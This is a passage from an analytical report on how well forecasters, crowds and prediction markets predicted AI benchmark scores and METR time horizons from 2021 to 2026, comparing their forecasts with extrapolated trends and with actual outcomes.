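For MMLU, which had a longer history, he relied more on the past rate of about 1.2 points a month. He expected progress to be 75% as fast over the next year, which would add 10.8 points. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the current record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. A system that combined the two models' strengths would score about 74.2%, so he added the 10.8 points to that score and forecast 85%.

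This counts some progress twice, because past records also came from developers combining earlier advances, and the past rate already includes those gains. The double count roughly offset the damping. After he allowed for other estimates and for an 18% chance of no new leading model, his median was 82%, almost exactly the result of extrapolating from the actual record at 1.2 points a month.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
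|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Past monthly gain continues | 85% | 82% |
| Logit line through two earlier records | 88% | 80% |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. On MATH, departing from the trend clearly improved his forecast, which missed by 3.4 points, compared with 15.5 for the simple extrapolation. On MMLU, his forecast was close to the extrapolation, and both were slightly too low.

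His reason for lowering the MATH forecast meets most of the conditions for an adjustment, although the exact figure of 60% was a guess. Almost all of the past gain had come from a single result, and the histories of other benchmarks showed what tends to follow such a jump.

Progress also came from roughly the sources Steinhardt had listed. OpenAI researchers set the MATH record by giving GPT-4 extra training on mathematics. He attributed about 11 points of the gain to a larger, better-trained model and 8 to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had overlooked that new models would learn from more data, and that they might be worse than Minerva in some ways, such as having less specialized mathematical training.

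The contest rules mattered almost as much as any of these. The same OpenAI paper reported a better way of choosing among answers that raised the score by about 10 points, but the result didn't count because the method used training data that the question excluded. If it had counted, the outcome would have been close to 80%, and Steinhardt's median would have been too low instead of too high.

### Metaculus and Hypermind on the same questions

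Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself because it had expected a little more progress and his error was larger on MMLU than on MATH. The two forecasts were not fully independent, since he had moved his MATH forecast toward the crowd's. Metaculus forecasters could also read in the question that the 2022 result had been far outside Hypermind's intervals, which gave them reason to expect faster progress and to set wider intervals.

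Hypermind's forecasters could update their predictions until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt published his, but the MMLU result was still far outside their distribution. Their July median was even below the 74.2% that Steinhardt thought developers could reach by combining two existing models. They did well on MATH, and Steinhardt judged their forecast better than his own because it was narrower and still contained the outcome. Their medians for 2023 were lower than Steinhardt's and the Metaculus crowd's on both benchmarks, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that they underestimated progress by the widest margins. However, only their miss on MMLU was large.

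A participant in the Hypermind contest later said that he had not forecast the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. An unpublished score is the strongest extra information a benchmark forecaster can have, but a duty of confidentiality may prevent them from using it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a much broader contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked alone and then in teams, and FRI rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

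Four of these were about the AI results in the table below, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to the actual result, presumably meaning progress at least that fast.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
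|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some superforecasters started from an outdated record score. Their first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Minerva reached around the time of submission. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to anticipate Minerva. They raised their forecasts in the later stage, and at least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress again. The forecasters could have avoided the initial error by using the latest record, even without any view about the future of AI.

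FRI also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither across the resolved questions. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

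That result doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the participants on AI benchmarks, because many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities, whose trends persisted, or unlikely events that did not happen. Both kinds of question favor simple algorithms. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, although the experts had given the AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had.

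Participants also made the opposite error, overestimating progress in two climate technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general reluctance to predict change can't explain both sets of errors.

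### Training budgets and training efficiency

The tournament's forecasts of inputs to AI systems show damping more clearly than its benchmark forecasts do, because past growth rates are available for comparison. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, by Rose Hadshar and FRI, compares the input forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI put annual growth in spending on the largest training runs at 34% to 91% (an 80% interval), while the superforecasters' forecasts implied 6% to 11% and the experts' implied 6% to 20%.

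Compounding makes this disagreement very large. At 11% annual growth, $60 million in 2023 becomes about $125 million in 2030. At 34% it becomes $465 million, and at 91% more than $5 billion. When Hadshar and FRI put the superforecasters' figures into Epoch AI's model of when AI might transform the economy, the median date moved from 2036 to 2065, mainly because of their spending figures.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters. Their growth rates are averages from 2024 to 2050, and no trend of 91% a year could last that long. By 2050, one training run would cost more than ten times the world's current annual output. The ranges are also of different kinds, because one end of the tournament's range is the growth rate between the 5th percentiles of the 2024 and 2050 forecasts, and the other is the rate between the 95th percentiles. Epoch AI also used 2023 research on spending,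 which participants could not have seen in October 2022.

But the participants' near-term forecasts were also low. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, below the $60 million that Epoch AI estimated for 2023 from the cost of GPT-4. Planned Obsolescence gives the two groups' forecasts for 2030 as roughly $100 million to $180 million. Even the higher figure implies growth of only 17% a year from $60 million in 2023.

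The teams gave specific reasons for their low forecasts. Training costs seemed to have stayed near $10 million for several years. An older, much steeper trend had already failed, since it implied that the largest experiment in 2021 should have cost at least $200 million, and GPT-3 had cost under $5 million. Technology companies were cutting budgets. Research on Chinchilla suggested that developers had made models too large for the available data, so one team expected GPT-4 to be about Chinchilla's size. Most of these reasons were about spending that outsiders could see, but GPT-4's budget was still secret.

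Discussion may have made the forecasts worse. A reader of FRI's full report noted, in a comment on the Planned Obsolescence article, that the experts started with much higher spending forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. But on existential risk, the tournament's main subject, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

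The clearest example of damping is a question on training efficiency, because the teams had the past trend available. It asked how much less computation a system would need to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers had cut the requirement 44-fold in seven years, an improvement of 72% a year. One team extended this trend exactly and got a 382-fold reduction by 2024 and a 9,768-fold reduction by 2030. But the median forecasts imply slower improvement between 2024 and 2030, at 23% to 58% a year among superforecasters and 41% to 70% among experts.

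One reason the teams gave was that nobody had submitted entries to the public leaderboard for this measure, which is a good reason to expect the published figure to stall whether or not the technology improves. A weaker reason was that such a rapid rate is "often very hard to sustain" and usually falls back toward the average. That could be said of any fast trend, and the team did not report how often it had been true. The forecasts were clearly damped, but without a reliable final figure for efficiency, it is unclear whether they were too low.

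### Errors in both directions on Metaculus

An older contest covered more kinds of AI questions. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023 and found the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which each outcome fell. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles.

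On average over all the questions, the crowd's forecasts were about right, but they erred in opposite directions on different kinds of questions. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also seemed to overestimate economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value, though that could have been chance. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic, with the outcome falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

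Prieto doubts that all the non-benchmark questions are very informative about AI. Some were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. The crowd was only a little more accurate than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible range. It was no less accurate on questions with distant deadlines.

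He also mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Lowering every AI forecast because of that finding would have made the benchmark forecasts of the next two years less accurate. The direction of past errors helps correct new forecasts only if the errors come from the same kind of question and forecasters keep erring in that direction.

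### Separating the trend's error from the forecaster's

Prieto compared forecasts with outcomes, not with past trends. An underestimate can therefore mean that forecasters damped a trend that continued, or that they extended it faithfully and progress accelerated. With B, F and A as before,

A − F = (A − B) + (B − F).

The first bracket is the trend's error, and the second is the forecaster's departure from the trend. For MATH in June 2023, the trend based on the simple monthly rate was 15.5 points too high. Steinhardt's forecast was 12.1 points below that trend, which removed 78% of the trend's error. For MMLU, the forecast was close to the trend. For MATH in June 2022, there was no trend to fit, so neither bracket has a value.

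The MATH case is the clearest test of a departure from trend in this group, and it supports damping. But it is a single forecast, and the forecaster resolved the question himself and built MATH with his research group. The many underestimates elsewhere are less independent than they appear, because the same few language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

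## Benchmark forecasts made from late 2024 to 2026, compared with past trends

By late 2024, several benchmarks had at least two record scores, enough to estimate roughly what a trend would have predicted. No published survey collected people's forecasts both before and after showing them a fitted trend, so any comparison between these forecasts and past trends relies on baselines reconstructed afterwards.

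The surveys mostly showed people the latest score. The largest survey, by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It showed respondents the best current score on each benchmark, some figures for human performance and occasionally an older score (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise gave panelists a historical value for many questions. One outdated value put the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI at 2%, while a later version of the same source implied about 4%.

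A small prediction market came closest to showing forecasters a trend. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), where traders bet play money, listed the doubling times that some of the answers implied: 9 months for a horizon of 6 hours, 7 months for 8 hours and 5.3 months for 12 hours. The traders' odds put the median at about 10 hours, which implies a doubling time of a little under six months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The market had only 17 traders and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the doubling times changed anyone's forecast.

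### Five benchmarks in 2025

AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with the organizers, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents already expected fast progress, unlike many participants in the 2021 and 2022 contests.

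Three of the five benchmarks are new to this report. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as editing documents.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Median's error | No-change error |
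|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 25.9 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 47.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 38.7 |

The median forecast was closer to the actual score than the no-change forecast on every benchmark. On the four benchmarks measured in percentages, it missed by an average of 10 points, compared with 40 for the no-change forecast. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, with reported scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Using these as the starting scores reduces the average no-change error to 30 points.

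Some of the outcomes are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven problems. The Cybench result is 32 of 39 tasks, because Anthropic did not reproduce the fortieth. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores come from different tests. The OSWorld outcome also rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI first published its analysis.

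### What a trend would have predicted

SWE-bench Verified allows the clearest reconstruction. OpenAI reported a score of 33.2% when it released the benchmark in August 2024, and by the beginning of December the record was 55%. In logits, this was a rise from −0.70 to 0.20, or 0.90 in about four months. Another 12 months at that rate would add 2.70, giving a logit of 2.90 and a score of about 95%.

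The median forecast was 7 points below that line, and the outcome was 7 points below the forecast, so by this measure the forecasters removed half of the trend's error. But the line is only an illustration, since it is based on two scores from different software systems. The record rose again to 62% later in December, and a line from August through that score reaches about 97%.

The assumed ceiling affects the forecast more. If 90% is the highest attainable score, the original two scores give a forecast of 87%, almost exactly the median. With a ceiling of 85%, they give 83%, close to the outcome. Some respondents expected scores to level off at around 90%, so the apparent damping may have been an ordinary trend forecast with a lower ceiling. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores near 80%, because the analyses it relied on put the share of faulty questions at 5 to 10%. It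 also found that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

Respondents' reasons for expecting a high score were mostly true but already reflected in the trend. They argued that coding suits reasoning models, that developers work specifically on this benchmark and that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Developers had also been working on the benchmark in autumn 2024, and a linear trend in logits already produces an S-curve with a steep middle. Reasoning models were the most likely to add information that the trend lacked, because they were new, but the outcome was still below the trend.

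Two other benchmarks have enough early scores for a rougher trend line. On OSWorld, the best score was 12.2% in April 2024 and 24.5% when the survey opened. A logit line through these scores reaches 70% at the end of 2025 if the 24.5% score dates from October, but 54% if it dates from the end of December. The median forecast of 60% lies between these values, so it is unclear whether the forecasters expected faster or slower progress than the trend. On RE-Bench, the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.39 and 0.61. A straight line through these scores reaches about 1.4, well above both the median forecast of 1.1 and the outcome of 1.13.

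The RE-Bench respondents whose forecasts fell between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to cite past rates of improvement, though they used different data and got different answers. Other respondents predicted more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems. Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the maximum. A quick check of it would have ruled out their forecasts, whatever their views on AI progress.

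### Why the Cybench forecasts were too low

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI found two likely causes in the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some said that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend, although past scores already reflected that difficulty. Others thought that developers would avoid publishing high scores, because evidence of hacking ability would bring scrutiny.

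Expecting developers to withhold results is a better kind of reason to adjust a forecast. It concerns the published score, it clearly favors a lower forecast, and past scores would not reflect a new reluctance to publish. But the respondents lacked evidence of how often developers had withheld such results before, and Anthropic published a high score. The same expectation may have contributed to another underestimate in the survey, where respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high".

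The starting score was also too low. The survey listed the record as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%, which Binksmith and colleagues did not know when they wrote the question. The median forecast implied a gain of 1.11 logits over the year. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 71% and cut the error from 20 points to 11. This suggests that the outdated record caused nearly half of the error, assuming respondents would have predicted the same gain from the higher score.

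An outdated starting figure also affected the survey's revenue forecasts. Respondents saw combined annualized revenue of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based partly on figures from August 2024, and predicted $16 billion. Epoch AI thinks the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion from the correct starting figure. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so revenue also grew much faster than they expected.

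### Before and after o3

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 forecasters answered the survey before the announcement of o3 and 275 answered after it. This is the closest these surveys come to an experiment in giving forecasters extra information, although the two groups were made up of different people.

The effect was largest on FrontierMath. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, which puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 51%. The overall median of 40% was close to the outcome of 40.7% because the two groups' errors offset each other.

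Early respondents had little to extrapolate from, because the best score was 2% and the benchmark was less than two months old. The o3 announcement then raised the record to 24%. Epoch AI interprets the later group's error as a slight overreaction to o3, but a difference in measurement could explain most of it. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, while Epoch AI's test determined the outcome, and o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests. The later group's median was about 1.18 logits above 24%. The same gain from 18.7% gives 43%, two percentage points above the outcome.

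A similar problem affected SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 did not count under the survey's rules because, according to Binksmith and colleagues, it was the best of five attempts at each problem. Anyone who started from that score was using one kind of measurement to predict another. The organizers also updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents reasoned from a starting score of 55%.

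In May 2025, a writer at Epoch AI expected the FrontierMath record to exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so he reasoned that a system that could do graduate mathematics might solve three-quarters of them. This reasoning went wrong because the levels did not separate the problems AI systems could solve from those they couldn't. One reason was that systems could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

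### Intervals and general views about AI

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and between 127 and 149 people gave a valid one for each benchmark. The outcome fell within 87% of the intervals for RE-Bench and for SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, very close to the intended 80%. For revenue, 58% of the AI Digest intervals contained the outcome. In the 2021 Hypermind contest, the restricted 90% intervals missed two of four outcomes.

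Broad expectations about AI did not separate good forecasters from bad ones. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Staff of the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects rapid progress, did well relative to others on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median respondent expected. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress. A tendency to predict high scores would explain both results.

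### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey, although she predicted too much progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Unlike the survey respondents, she later stated the trend she had started from, how far she had moved from it and why.

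The record for METR's 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra later explained in Planned Obsolescence that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. More recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

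Her reason was that she was unsure which period of past data to use, and METR's three doubling times differ because of the same choice. If the horizon doubled every four months from the release of Claude Opus 4.5, it would reach about 47 hours. Her median of 24 hours is only a quarter of the way from the slow trend to the fast one on a logarithmic scale, so she adjusted toward the recent data but gave most of the weight to the older data. Equal weight would have given a median of about 30 hours.

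Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Growing from 12 to 100 hours in under 11 months would require doubling about every 3.5 months, slightly faster than the recent trend of every four months. The recent trend would give 78 hours, and the long-run trend of doubling every seven months would give about 35. Her original forecast was close to the long-run trend.

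The single measurement that prompted this change was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. Cotra also relied on other evidence. The model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and AI agents elsewhere had completed precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

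She also gave a reason to expect growth to speed up. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project often consists of smaller pieces. An AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much longer projects by dividing them up. The past trend doesn't reflect this effect because METR's tasks had been too short to show it. She expects it to work only partly, since dividing up a large project is difficult.

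*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), published in October, points to a different problem with extending the trend. It re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily beyond that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who knew this in early 2025 could have expected slower growth, because leading systems had just passed through the easy range, but horizons grew about twelvefold in the following year.

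In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, 16 hours being the limit of reliable measurement. The true horizon could be 24 hours or 100, so although Cotra's forecast was probably too low, the size of the error is unknown.

### Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index

Cotra's median ECI forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, in line with the trend. The record, held by Gemini 3 Pro, was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Adding a full year's growth to the record gives 169.5, and extrapolating from Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025 gives about 171.

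This forecast has held up much better. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project in August, gives the current level as 161 and the growth rate as 15 points a year. In September, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. Extending the original trend from Gemini 3 Pro's release gives about 166 for that date. That left the record two points below Cotra's median with almost four months left, so the final value could easily exceed it.

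The choice of past data mattered less for the ECI forecast than for METR's. Recent estimates of ECI growth ranged from about 14 to 16 points a year, which changes a one-year forecast by about two points. METR's forecast varied by a factor of more than five depending on which of three windows of past data was used. Cotra's success on the index is evidence for extending a steady trend, but not much evidence of her ability to adjust one, since she hardly adjusted it.

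In August, she also checked ten predictions about whether AI systems could do particular tasks by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimates that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, games somewhat ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule. She relied heavily on two AI models to grade the predictions and warns that tasks that are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. These judgments are looser than benchmark scores, but they suggest that she also underestimated progress outside her horizon forecast.

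### The AI Futures Project's doubling times

Other forecasters also changed the growth rate they applied to METR's horizon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They gave three reasons: METR's revised task set showed a faster trend, new models had continued the rapid growth since 2024, and they had analyzed the existing data further.

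Most of this change in the forecasts is refitting rather than judgmental adjustment, because forecasters added new scores to the data and gave recent growth more weight. But some of the shift reflects METR's change of task set, not faster progress. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives about 47 hours at the end of 2026, 4.5 months gives 63 hours, and 4 months gives 78 hours.

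By August the group relied less on time horizons for its longer forecasts because, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or how much growth will speed up before then. The group now gives most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, which is harder to measure but easier to connect to replacing programmers. These unknowns are not a reason to abandon the trend when predicting METR's next published figure.

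### The expert panel on coding and mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. In late 2025 the institute asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult competitive programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

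Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early. FRI says the question can no longer resolve below 33%, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

However, 33% is only five problems out of 15, and the experts' forecast of 14% was about two. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the four best models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved two that none of them had.

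Chance strongly affects scores on a set of only 15 problems. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about 5% of the time. The problem set changes every quarter and the highest result counts, so over four sets the chance rises to about 18%. Luck alone probably does not explain the 33%, but a forecaster should have raised the upper end of the interval to allow for a lucky set. Extrapolating a trend would not have helped, because one correct answer out of 15 is too little data to estimate a rate of growth.

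The panel also expected slow progress on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert predicted a score of 75% on its first three tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. By Epoch AI's figures, the record rose from 18.7% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. If it kept rising at the same rate in logits, it would reach 75% in spring 2027. The experts made their forecasts before the end of 2025, so they did not have all of these data. Cotra did, and she estimated that her ECI forecast for the end of 2026 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, though she expected the actual score to be nearer 80%.

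### The expert panel on time horizons

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked the panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The survey gave the record as 1.5 hours. Counting the 255 days from the survey's opening to 31 December, the trend forecasts are:

| Doubling time | Growth by 31 December 2026 | Forecast |
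|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2.35 times | 3.5 hours |
| 4.2 months (128 days) | 3.99 times | 6.0 hours |

The 207-day rate is close to METR's long-run trend, and the 4.2-month rate is within the range of the AI Futures Project's new estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The expert median implies a doubling time of 216 days. Experts and superforecasters predicted almost exactly what the slower, 207-day rate implies, whether or not they intended to.

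On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Measured by publication dates, the record had more than doubled in less than three weeks, but part of the jump came from the delay between a system's release and METR's result. Both forecasts would have been higher if the trend had started at the release of the previous record holder instead of the survey's opening date. The experts' median forecast for the year's record was only 18 minutes above the new result, with more than seven months left.

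The panel's long-range forecasts show much stronger damping. FRI also asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The slow trend, starting from 1.5 hours, reaches eight hours in September 2027, and the fast trend does so in February 2027.

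The experts' two answers imply an abrupt slowdown. Their medians go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in about eight months, then take until 2030 to reach eight hours. If 2030 means the end of that year, the implied doubling time rises from seven months to more than three years. The questions differ, since succeeding on all tasks of eight hours or more is harder than having a fitted horizon of eight hours, and medians from different questions may not reflect any one person's view. But a gap this large suggests that many experts expected the trend to continue for the rest of the year and then slow greatly.

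FRI's account gives no specific cause for such a slowdown. A forecaster can check for this kind of inconsistency by converting each long-range answer into a doubling time and asking what would change the rate.

### The 2026 AI Digest survey

AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions resolve on 31 December. It covers benchmark results, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. It asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizon instead of the highest time horizon, so respondents have to think directly about growth. The resolution rule fits a line to the record-setting systems of the preceding 12 months, which gives more stable results than comparing two records.

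Prediction markets on the same questions show some forecasters' views after the survey closed. In early March, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* had a median between 3.5 and 4 months. One trader had applied the survey's rule to the systems released in the year before Claude Opus 4.6 and got 3.7 months, so the market's median was close to a simple continuation of recent growth. Traders put the chance of a doubling time below three months at 18% and the chance of one above seven months at 5%.

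Those odds had moved quickly. Before the survey closed, a trader could bet on a doubling time below three months at odds of only 7%. Around 1 February, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 53% chance of a horizon above 20 hours and a 34% chance of one above 24 hours. The median was between 20 and 21 hours, which implies a doubling time of just under seven months from Claude Opus 4.5. Traders in this market were following the long-run trend just before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, while traders in the other market were following the recent trend a month later. Both markets were small, with 30 and 63 traders.

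The traders' reasons varied widely in quality. One argued that doubling times were "obviously, predictably, and observably decreasing" and that expecting a constant rate showed poor thinking, but he did not identify a cause or count how often such accelerations had continued. Another pointed out a specific fact that anyone using the older figures would have missed: METR's new task set had raised the horizons measured for late 2025, so growth during 2026 would start from a higher level and look slower.

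The market on the ECI also stayed near the trend. In March 2026, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* had a median of about 172, compared with 171 from extending the trend from Gemini 3 Pro's score to the end of the year. Traders gave a 38% chance of a final score below 170 and a 33% chance of 175 or more.

The new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in METR's November update may complicate the time-horizon question. Newsroom America reports that capabilities that can be checked automatically kept improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The survey's rule allows an updated task set only if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, and Lifland makes the final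 decision. A respondent could correctly predict the growth of AI coding ability and still lose points because of which tasks count.

The continuing trend on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to work inside companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems completed at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His evidence would be a reason to lower a forecast of how long AI systems can work unaided on a company's own research, but not a forecast of METR's next measurement, which uses different tasks.
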